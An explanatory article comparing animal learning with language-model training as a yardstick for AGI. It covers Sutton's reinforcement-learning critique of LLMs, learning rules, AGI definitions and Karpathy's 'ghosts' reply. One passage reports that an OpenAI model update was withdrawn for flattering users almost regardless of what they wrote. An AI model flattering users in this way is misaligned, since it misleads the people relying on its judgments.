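# Animal learning as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence

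## What is being compared, and for what purpose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can learn and do the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about how to build one and how close today's systems come, and they often cite animals in both debates. A squirrel learns all day from what happens to it. A human brain learns a language, a trade and the streets of a new town on about 20 watts of power. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from far more text than anyone could read, and its developer normally freezes what it has learned before releasing it. Some people take these contrasts as evidence that AI research is taking the wrong approach, while others think animals and machines can develop similar abilities in different ways.

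The comparison is about as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) guessed that sixty people might write a program for an adult mind by hand in fifty years. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. If the newborn mind resembles a notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, the program could be short and teaching would supply the rest. Turing did not expect to get this "child machine" right at the first attempt. He likened the search to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought it would go faster than evolution, since an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can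 choose the next mutation instead of waiting for a lucky one.

The current round of the dispute began in September 2025 with Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Richard Sutton. Sutton, a founder of the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards, argues that LLMs are a dead end because, unlike animals, they do not learn from their own experience.

### How animals learn

Psychologists describe much of animal learning with a few basic processes. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dog, for example, hears a bell before each meal and comes to expect food when it rings. In instrumental learning, also called operant conditioning, consequences change behaviour, so a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often. In observational learning, one individual learns a skill by watching another, as a young Arctic hunter learns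 from elders how to find a seal and prepare the meat safely.

Classical conditioning concerns prediction and instrumental learning concerns action, though the two overlap, because an animal that acts for reward also has to learn how its surroundings behave. An influential account of the predictive kind, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, treats learning as the correction of errors. On each trial the animal's expectation changes by

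α × (λ − V)

where V is how strongly all the cues present lead the animal to expect the food, λ is what actually arrives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose food always follows the bell (λ = 1) and α is 0.2. The expectation climbs from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49, in ever smaller steps as the error shrinks. If the bell already predicts the food fully, a light that comes on together with the bell teaches the dog almost nothing, since no error remains to correct.

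Machine learning uses much the same arithmetic. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) likens classical conditioning to training a network to predict, and instrumental learning to training it by reward. He also quotes Rescorla's remark that a standard learning rule for neural networks is virtually identical to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Rothschild grants that the likeness is limited, since AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters and use algorithms that have no known counterpart in the brain.

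There is less agreement about observational learning. Sutton told Patel that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), however, lists observational learning among six kinds of learning that an AGI should be capable of, along with associative learning, reinforcement learning, concept formation, learning skills through practice, and language learning.

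### How developers make a language model, and how it adapts afterwards

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, which store what the network learns during training. Before training, the weights contain nothing useful.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of advanced AI, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

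Two further kinds of training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples that pair an input with the right output, such as a question with a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the developer's software rewards some and penalises others, which makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may reflect the preferences of human judges or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of them. He therefore wanted to give his child machine instructions in a language as well. A modern model has already learned a great deal of language before reinforcement learning begins.

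After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and conversations with users don't change them. The developer may train the model further and issue an update. Researchers have also tried other arrangements, including an experiment in which a model edited some of its own weights, as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But models usually follow the pattern Rothschild describes, with slow learning in training and fast processing in use. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

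A released model can still adapt in two other ways. The first is in-context learning, in which the model adjusts to its current input. A model that is given a few sentences in an invented code, along with their translations, may well be able to translate the next one, but nothing of the code remains in its weights after the conversation ends.

The other is stored notes, which software around the model saves as text and puts back into the input later. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers developers a tool that the model uses to check a directory of memory files before a task and to write down what it learns during the task. For ordinary users, Claude has kept a running summary of each user's role and preferences between chats since March 2026, as Shannon Glennon explains in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*.

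Notes can hold lessons from past attempts as well as preferences. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a firm called The Memory Company had two models with frozen weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, attempt tasks repeatedly. After each attempt, its software turned the feedback into written rules that the model could look up next time. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated but stayed level for the same models without this memory. The firm also gave each model the other's rules, a kind of transfer that no one can make between two squirrels.

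The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it, which requires a system to refine its internal representations and generalise to new tasks. A system that keeps a notebook of rules does not fit clearly into either category, because its behaviour improves with experience while the network that reads the notebook stays the same. Whether this improvement counts as learning depends partly on what one requires of an AGI.

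### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the companies that build the models and tend to be shaped by those companies' products. It also reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top engineers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when it will arrive to differing definitions.

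One main kind of AGI definition is economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify what counts as "most". The other main kind is cognitive and defines AGI by comparison with living learners. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They take ten broad abilities from a theory of human abilities based on a century of test results, and make each worth 10% of a total score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

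Both models scored zero on one of the ten abilities, storing new long-term memories. The test items are modest, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or applying a format agreed earlier in the week. Because the ten abilities are weighted equally, a system could fail every one of these items and still score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent, whatever its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They write that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score. The underlying theory is independent of AI, but it does not include the weights, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly asks people who adapt human tests to machines to disclose such choices.

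Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning and memory, and propose to place each AI system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of those adults in each faculty. They observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and they think a robust system should acquire new knowledge and keep it.

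The two schemes could disagree about a model that relies on stored notes. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, however it remembers, although they concede that tools can make test results harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and outside databases as workarounds that hide a missing memory. So if a model looks up yesterday's name in a file, the first group might give it credit for remembering, while the second might suspect that it lacks the memory being tested. Both have reasons for their choice. A user who wants the name does not care where it was stored, but someone forecasting what the system could do after months in a job has reason to ask whether a file will be enough.

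### Four uses of the comparison

People who bring up animals in these arguments may be doing any of four things, and they do not always say which.

The most modest use of the comparison is as an existence proof, in which an actual case shows that something is possible. Patel remarked to Sutton that all mammals seem to learn continually and that AI systems do not. If brains are physical systems, then a physical system can keep learning throughout its life without a separate training phase. The argument is hard to attack because one case is enough. It leaves open, among other things, how the brain does this and whether an affordable computer could do it too.

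Using an animal as a guide to design is bolder than using it as proof that general learning is possible. Turing's child machine and Sutton's remark that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence are both examples. Anyone who argues this way has to identify which features are essential. Turing was willing to leave out legs and perhaps eyes, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication. He kept a simple learner followed by a long education. A critic can accept that brains prove general learning possible and still think Turing kept the wrong features, or that engineers have found a route that no animal took.

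Animals can serve as a yardstick for measuring a machine's performance. The scheme of Burnell and colleagues is the clearest current example of this use, and it shows how separate measurement can be from design. They measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, and they think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. The choice of yardstick also matters. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six ways of defining intelligence, including IQ scores, adaptation to an environment and efficiency of learning. A squirrel might do very well on adaptation even though it has no IQ score.

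The remaining use is to estimate the resources that a machine would need, which Turing also did. Estimates of the brain's storage in his day ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the lower values and supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits (125 megabytes) to pass for a person in typed conversation, at least with a blind interlocutor. He added that computer components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and concluded that the main problem was programming. Nobody could have predicted from his figures when the programming would be done, because a resource estimate can't provide a date unless the method has been settled on other grounds.

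The same brain can be good evidence for one of these purposes and poor evidence for another. Suppose Turing was wrong about the notebook, and evolution fills many of its pages before birth. The existence proof would still hold, because people still learn what they learn. The design would not, since a short program plus schooling would no longer be enough. An estimate of resources based on one lifetime would be too low, because it would leave out the resources evolution used to fill those pages. An adult's test score would still work as a yardstick, because it is the same wherever the ability came from.

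A squirrel shows as well as a person does that lifelong learning is possible, and if Sutton is right, it is the better of the two to study. But it is nearly useless as a benchmark for AGI, because the definitions above require abilities, such as mathematics, that machines already have and squirrels never will.

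## The case for taking animals as the model

Richard Sutton bases his case for studying squirrels on a definition from John McCarthy, who named the field of AI. McCarthy called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and a squirrel has goals and some ability to achieve them. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton said that a squirrel can always get into your bird feeder, whatever obstacles you put in its way. People achieve a wider range of goals, but he considers that a difference of degree. He told Patel that language is "a small veneer" over what we share with other animals, so understanding a squirrel would bring us "almost all the way there".

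Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so anyone who hopes to replicate intelligence should study what sets people apart. Sutton appealed to Moravec's paradox. Chess and other things people consider advanced turned out to be fairly easy for computers, while seeing and moving about, which any mammal can do, turned out to be hard. If squirrels already have the hard part, it makes sense to study them. But the paradox doesn't measure how much people add to what squirrels have, and "almost all the way" is Sutton's guess.

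### Learning from a stream

Sutton describes an animal's life as a stream of sensation, action and reward that runs from birth to death. Intelligence means changing the actions to get more reward. The reward depends on the agent, the field's word for anything that senses and acts. A chess program's reward is winning, and a squirrel's may be nuts. For animals in general, he suggests pleasure and the avoidance of pain, plus some reward for understanding their surroundings better.

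An agent's knowledge is about the stream too. It consists of predictions about what will happen if the agent does something, or about which events tend to follow others. A squirrel that expects a thin branch to hold its weight can test this by jumping onto it. It needs no teacher or separate training phase because it can keep correcting its predictions through ordinary experience.

This is the basis of Sutton's complaint about LLMs. They learn from records of what people said in various situations, so in his view they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that predicting the next word and adjusting when the prediction is wrong is the kind of learning Sutton recommends. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, and that the model does not change when the world responds to it, for instance when a user says something unexpected. His answer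 fits a released model's weights, but it fits pretraining less well, because there the text that actually comes next does correct the model's prediction.

Sutton also complains that LLMs have no goal. He does not count predicting text as one because even accurate predictions do not influence anything. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he distinguished mathematics, where a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions, from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. By June 2026 he was making a stronger claim. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot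 evaluate its own outputs. This claim is too strong for systems trained with an automatic checker, because the checker evaluates their outputs. AI has made real discoveries in mathematics, where such checkers work best.

### The agent's four parts and the temporal-difference rule

Sutton divides an agent into four parts. The policy chooses an action for each situation. The value function rates how well things are going by predicting the reward still to come. Perception turns raw sensation into a representation of the agent's current situation. The model of the world predicts what each action would lead to. For example, when a squirrel stands at the foot of an oak, perception registers the tree and the absence of dogs, the model predicts that climbing leads to a certain branch, the value function rates that branch highly, and the policy sends the squirrel up.

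Most of what the agent knows is in its model of the world. Patel asked how a reward, which carries so little information, could teach a new employee everything they need to learn about the clients and the company. Sutton said it doesn't have to, because the agent learns its model from everything it senses, and reward is a small but crucial part of that. He includes more than physics in the model, such as knowing how to get from California to Edmonton.

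Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, and the value function is Sutton's way of dealing with the delay. It learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method he set out in 1988. After each step the agent computes

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one it has just reached, and r is any reward it received on the way. V is the agent's current estimate of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The first two terms together give a new estimate of the value of s, made with one more step of information. The agent then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way towards that new estimate. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same form, but it makes the correction only after the outcome of the trial, whereas a TD learner corrects each estimate using the next one.

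Suppose that an acorn is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The squirrel values the foot of the oak at 0.4. It climbs to a branch that it values at 0.8, because it has often found acorns there. It has not eaten anything yet, so r is 0:

error = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32

Before the squirrel has found any acorns, the value of the foot of the tree rises by 0.1 × 0.32, to 0.432, and the policy assigns a higher probability to climbing from there.

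Now suppose the squirrel finds the branch bare and gives up, with no further reward to expect. The error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the branch's value drops to 0.72. The foot of the tree keeps its value of 0.432 until the next climb, when the error there is 0.9 × 0.72 − 0.432 = 0.216. This still reinforces climbing, but less than before. Increases and decreases in value spread backwards, one step per visit, from the places where rewards turn up to the choices that lead there. Sutton's own example is chess, where taking a piece raises the player's estimate of winning and so reinforces the move at once. He thinks a startup founder keeps going for ten years in much the same way.

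The best evidence that animals do something like this comes from recordings of dopamine-releasing nerve cells in monkeys, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted in 1997. The cells' firing changed in the way a TD error would. They fired in a burst when a monkey got juice it did not expect. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, the burst followed the cue instead of the juice. If the cue came but the juice did not, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

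That is impressive support for one part of the agent, but not for the others. Perception, for example, has to represent the world so that what the agent learns from one oak helps with the next. Sutton told Patel that no existing method is good at this kind of generalisation, and that AI systems that do generalise well do so because researchers tinkered with them until they did. So he recommends the squirrel as a guide to design without yet knowing how to build one of its most important components.

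### Why learning never stops

If a squirrel could learn everything about its wood, it could stop learning. Sutton believes that no agent can ever reach that point, and he calls his reason the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed, then his doctoral student, gave an early version in a talk that the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute summarised (Amii, 2023). He argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Javed and Sutton turned this into a paper in 2024.

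In a small world such as noughts and crosses, which has a few thousand positions, a program can store the best move for each position and never learn again. A squirrel in a wood has to deal with weather, hawks and other squirrels whose brains are as complicated as its own. An agent too small to store the right response to everything has to approximate. The best approximation for one wood in autumn will not be the best for another in spring, so an agent that moves about, or whose surroundings change, does better if it keeps adjusting. Sutton gave Patel the example of people at work, who become useful by learning what their particular clients like, as opposed to the average client, and nobody could have taught them that beforehand.

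Javed thinks AI companies are making "a big mistake" when they train models on synthetic data, meaning examples that a program generates, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sonya Huang pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers at those companies keep comparing the simulator with the road and fixing it, so the people are learning from experience on the car's behalf. He would rather the agent built and corrected its own simulator. His reply is about who improves the simulator, and it doesn't refute Huang's point that training mostly in simulation can work.

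*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the hypothesis with a more serious rival, the idea that neural networks converge on the same picture of reality as they grow and take on more tasks. If they do, an agent trained on enough generated worlds might handle the real one immediately. Which view is right may depend on what the agent still has to learn. A big enough network could plausibly learn all the physics it needs in advance, because physics is the same everywhere. But a squirrel cannot work out from general knowledge where it buried yesterday's acorn. The hypothesis is convincing about facts of that sort, but it does not settle whether an agent has to change its weights to learn them or could simply write them down.

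Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument in *The World Is Bigger!* by treating the agent as a program running inside a larger computation. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns on or off according to its eight neighbours. An agent made of these cells is always smaller than its world, no matter how much it grows. They score the agent on "interactivity", which is high when the agent's behaviour keeps becoming more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. They show that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best score.

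Much of that result comes from the choice of score. In the experiments, they measure interactivity as the reduction in prediction error that an agent gains by continuing to learn, compared with an agent that has stopped, so an agent that has stopped learning scores zero by definition. The mathematics shows that a world in which learning must never stop is a coherent idea, but it doesn't show that an office assistant works in such a world. The experiments are more troubling for current methods, because deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes LLMs, struggled to keep learning in this setting, while simpler linear networks did better the larger they were.

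### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI startup, and founded Oak Lab with Javed, where he can test his ideas. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. The lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

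Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, the design that shares the lab's name, describes an agent whose components all learn continually and which keeps creating its own abstractions. The agent builds a feature, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so, learns a model of what results, and plans with the model. A squirrel working this way would notice that being on top of the feeder is a distinctive situation, practise getting there, learn roughly how long it takes, and then plan with "get on top of the feeder" as a single step instead of forty separate muscle movements.

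Each weight in the design also has its own step size, the amount by which it moves in response to an error. According to the lab's first research post, the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so a network learns from noise as well as from real patterns. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, raises a weight's step size when its recent corrections keep pointing in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. A squirrel that learned this way would soon stop changing what it expects of oaks every time the wind blew. In the lab's tests, a new version for neural networks found the real pattern where the standard method fitted the noise. Sutton expects that separate step sizes, together with continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units to a network, will also prevent catastrophic forgetting.

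The methods learn from each moment as it comes, without storing or replaying data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* (2024) likens this "streaming" approach to natural learning. According to the paper, reinforcement learning with deep networks almost always relies on stored batches of experience because streaming versions are often unstable and fail to learn. It introduces algorithms meant to overcome this problem. Javed acknowledges that the lab's approach will perform worse than existing ones before it performs better, and he thinks that is why large companies with products to sell will not try it.

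On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton said he takes a lot from babies and animals, but as "a source of inspiration but not constraint". He is happy to depart from nature where machines have an advantage. For example, a robot could start with a copy of what an older robot knows, while every young squirrel has to start over. He also called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and put fluent language at 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards, but he thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with the new algorithms.

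### A version with more room for watching

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), the cognitive scientist Dupoux and the AI researchers LeCun and Malik start from the same complaint as Sutton. They write that a model learns essentially nothing after its release, and that human experts do its learning for it by choosing the data, designing the stages of training and building a new model when the world changes. Their remedy also comes from animals and children, but it gives observation a much larger role than Sutton's does.

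One proposed architecture has three parts, including System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. Babies learn about faces mostly by observing. At six months they can distinguish between monkey faces as well as they can between human faces, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces. Infants learn to walk by acting. They roll, crawl and wobble rather than starting by copying how adults walk. Each system makes up for a weakness in the other. It is hard to tell causes from coincidences just by watching, and trial and error is very slow in a body that can move in hundreds of ways unless observation has already narrowed down what to try.

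System M controls when a learner watches, acts or goes over old memories. Dupoux and colleagues cite macaques and birds of the crow family that switch between watching others and working things out for themselves, depending on how new the task is and how well they are doing.

Much of System A would fit inside Sutton's model of the world, which also learns from what the agent sees and not just from reward. The two sides disagree about whose experience an agent should learn from. Sutton's agent learns from its own experience, and he regards other people's text as a poor substitute. Dupoux and colleagues count the pretraining of language models as an example of System A, but they object that it happens only once, in an order that engineers fixed beforehand, and has no connection with action. They want robots to learn skills by watching videos of people, and they treat imitation as a real ability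 found in several species.

They also disagree with Sutton about System M, which in their scheme does not learn during the agent's life. Evolution fixed it in animals, and they suggest that engineers could find a good version by simulating millions of whole lives and keeping the versions that work. Sutton would be unlikely to accept this, because he wants every component to keep learning and distrusts simulated worlds. If simulations are as small as he thinks, a System M that evolved in one might suit only that simulation.

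The animal evidence in the paper is also awkward for Oak Lab. When a rat pauses after a run, the nerve cells that mark the places it has just visited fire again, much faster and sometimes in reverse order. Something similar happens during sleep. Researchers have linked this replay to planning and updating values. Rats therefore appear to store and reuse experience, much like the deep-learning programs Oak Lab hopes to replace. Sutton can say that animals are not a constraint, but then he has to defend learning without replay on engineering grounds and can't argue that it is how animals learn.

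### Do animals learn from examples?

Sutton denies that imitation is a basic process of animal learning. He also told Patel that supervised learning, which is learning from examples of the correct output, does not happen in nature. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. He needs both claims for animals to count as evidence against the way developers train language models.

His view of imitation goes back to the beginnings of experimental psychology. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats and dogs in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. Animals that had watched another one escape did no better than those that had not. They learned by trial and error, and from this Thorndike derived the law of effect, the principle behind instrumental learning. Edward Wasserman, who has studied pigeons for more than 40 years, says in Nautilus' *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon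 Brains to Machine Consciousness* that his birds still learn difficult conceptual tasks by this mechanism.

Later experiments with primates contradicted Thorndike. In 2005 Andrew Whiten, Victoria Horner and Frans de Waal taught one chimpanzee from each of two groups a different way to get food out of the same device, by poking with a stick or by lifting. When the two rejoined their groups, most of the others in each group took up the method its trained member used. In a third group, which had no trained member, no chimpanzee worked out how to get the food. Francys Subiaul and colleagues reported in 2004 that two macaques learned to touch a set of pictures in the right order faster if they had first watched an experienced monkey do it. The pictures changed places on the screen from trial to trial, so the macaques had learned the order itself and not the other monkey's arm movements. Peter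 Weigl and Elinor Hanson found in 1980 that red squirrels also improved faster at opening hickory nuts if they had watched an experienced squirrel feed.

Animals do learn by watching, but imitation may still not be a basic process. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that social learning uses the same associative machinery as any other learning, and is social because the animal pays attention to its companions. If she is right, Sutton doesn't need to add imitation to his list of basic processes. But a designer who took the list as complete might leave out something that made a big difference to those chimpanzees.

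#### Cultural learning

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the strongest case that imitation matters in people. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans dominate the planet because they learn from one another so faithfully that useful practices build up over generations, including practices that nobody understands. Patel put Henrich's seal-hunting example to Sutton. The book's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is harder to explain as learning from reward. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but people who eat the root that way may develop cyanide poisoning over years.

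A cook who learned only from her own rewards would drop the extra steps. They take days of work, the food tastes fine without them, and the harm comes too late for her to connect it with skipping them. TD learning can bridge a delay when recognisable events link the action to the outcome, but she would see none. Real cooks keep the steps and stay healthy because they do what their mothers did.

Sutton told Patel that he agreed with Henrich's account but still considers cultural learning a small addition to trial and error and prediction. It may well need little brain machinery of its own, but it supplies a very large share of what people know, including most of the reading, writing and mathematics that definitions of AGI require. Leaving it for later is reasonable when the goal is a machine that solves the physical problems animals solve, but strange when the goal is AGI.

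#### Muscle commands and birdsong

Sutton said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but no one tells the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". The child hears a sound and has to discover the movements. Javed added that the teacher's own movements would be the wrong answer anyway, because the same commands in a different mouth would make a different sound. A demonstration therefore doesn't give the learner the correct output, so in Sutton's sense no animal learns to move by supervised learning.

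Songbirds make a good test. A young white-crowned sparrow that hears adult song in its first weeks will sing a close match months later, when it starts to sing. Masakazu Konishi showed in 1965 that a sparrow he deafened after it had heard the song, but before it had sung, grew up to sing abnormally. The bird evidently stores a memory of the song and then needs to hear its own attempts to match it. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues found a likely mechanism in zebra finches. They played a distorting sound over some of a bird's syllables, so that the bird seemed to have sung badly. Certain dopamine cells fired less after a distorted syllable, and fired more when a syllable that was often distorted came out clean. This matches the pattern in Schultz's monkeys, with good singing as the reward.

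Sutton is right that nobody gives a songbird its muscle commands and that the bird finds them by trying. But he is wrong if he means that the learner has no target. He told Patel that there are no targets for an infant's actions, though he allowed that the infant may want to make the same sounds. That kind of goal is central to how a songbird learns, because the bird judges its attempts against the song it remembers.

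Dupoux and colleagues call the gap between seeing an action and being able to perform it the "retargeting problem". Many robotics teams avoid it by having a person operate the robot while a computer records the commands. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart described a more general solution in 1992. A learner first babbles to find out what sound each command produces. It can then work backward from an error in the sound, such as a pitch that was too low, to a correction in the command. With a good enough model of its own body, as Sutton's agent would have, a learner can get nearly as much from a demonstration as from the commands themselves.

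#### The cerebellum

Part of the brain may even do something close to supervised learning. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed theories of how the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, learns from errors. Each of its main output cells receives a hundred thousand or more weak inputs carrying information about the body and its surroundings, and one very strong input from a climbing fibre. In the version that Albus and later Masao Ito developed, the climbing fibre signals an error, and the weak inputs active at the time lose some of their influence.

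The standard example of supervised correction is a reflex that steadies the eyes. When you turn your head, your eyes turn the other way to keep the image still. If you put on magnifying glasses, the usual eye movement is too small and the image slides across the retina. The direction of the slide shows which way the movement was wrong, and over hours and days the reflex grows stronger. A golf coach who says "a bit further left" is giving this kind of correction, whereas a score of "six out of ten" is a reward, which doesn't show the direction of the error.

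The details of the theory are in dispute. In 2011, Martijn Schonewille and colleagues found that mice without the weakening of inputs that Ito described could still learn movements normally. Even if the theory is right, the animal has no outside teacher, since the error comes from its own movement and evolution supplied the goal of a steady image. Sutton could fairly say that this is not learning from examples of desired behaviour. But the error signal would still weaken his broader claim that nothing in nature resembles supervised learning, because supervised learning gets much of its efficiency from a signal that shows which way to correct an output.

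The muscle-command argument does not apply to language models. They learn from text and produce text, so a demonstration is already in the form of the correct output and needs no retargeting. In a follow-up to the interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts for one token (a word or piece of a word). There is no sharp line between the two, but imitation gives the learner more information about a mistake. If a model chose from 100,000 possible tokens and learned only that its choice was wrong, it would have ruled out one of them, whereas in pretraining it is given the token that actually appeared in the text.

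## The case that language models are a different kind of mind

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran the team behind Tesla's self-driving software, published a reply to Patel's interview with Sutton within days. He accepts much of Sutton's criticism, including the point that animals do not learn by supervised learning. But in *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) argues that LLM developers are not building animals, and so should not expect their systems to develop as animals do. He calls these systems "ghosts", meaning imperfect replicas of people, distilled from the documents people have written.

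### What shaped each kind of mind

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. An animal's ancestors had to survive in a dangerous physical world, reproduce, and deal with allies and rivals of their own species. He thinks these pressures produced fear, curiosity, the pursuit of status, and the large share of the brain devoted to understanding others. For language models, pretraining favours whatever best imitates human text, and reinforcement learning favours whatever collects the reward on a set of tasks. The company then tries different versions on its users and keeps the one they come back to. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution and expects it to produce models that flatter users.

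There is good evidence that language models flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it praised almost anything users wrote. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The closest animal case may be the dog, which people bred partly for its friendliness.

Karpathy also expects a model's abilities to be more uneven than an animal's. A squirrel that forages well but ignores hawks leaves few descendants, whereas a model that writes good code can sell well even if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The contrast is real, but he overstates it when he writes that failing at any task means death for an animal. A reed warbler, for example, will go on feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size. LeCun maintains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that even human intelligence is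 "very specialized", citing a $30 gadget that can beat people at chess. Animals have gaps too, mostly at tasks their ancestors seldom needed to do well.

A bigger difficulty is that different origins can produce similar results. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes because there are a limited number of good ways to form an image. Karpathy himself told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that he keeps finding surprising similarities between LLMs and people. He compares what a model retains in its weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the text in its current input to working memory. A list of differences also doesn't show which ones matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks the important one is sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs.

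Karpathy's career provides more direct evidence for starting from text. At OpenAI, around 2016, he worked on an agent that was meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and it came across rewards too rarely to learn from them. Agents can now use computers, but developers build them on a language model that has already learned something about web pages. This is why he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a workable substitute for whatever lets a newborn zebra run. The agent's failure is only one case, and computers have become far more powerful since, so it doesn't show that learning from scratch is hopeless.

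Karpathy disagrees with Sutton mostly about where to start, and he concedes a lot to Sutton's side. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) holds that general methods that use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. LLM researchers often cite it in support of their work, but Karpathy grants that their models depend on human text, which is finite, and on human engineers at every stage. He thinks animal intelligence contains powerful ideas that LLMs still lack, and he suggests looking for them in curiosity, play, competition among many agents, and culture. He told Patel that developers should make their models more animal-like over time. He also puts the chance that he is wrong in double digits.

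### Planes and birds

Karpathy suggests that ghosts may turn out to be to animals what planes are to birds. The comparison is an old one in AI. The textbook section *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (artint.info) describes two ways to study flight. One is to examine birds, bats and insects, conclude that flying means flapping, and test the idea by strapping feathers to your arms, as Icarus did. The other is to look for the principles of flight and build something that uses them, even if it is otherwise nothing like a bird. The second method produced aeroplanes and the science of aerodynamics.

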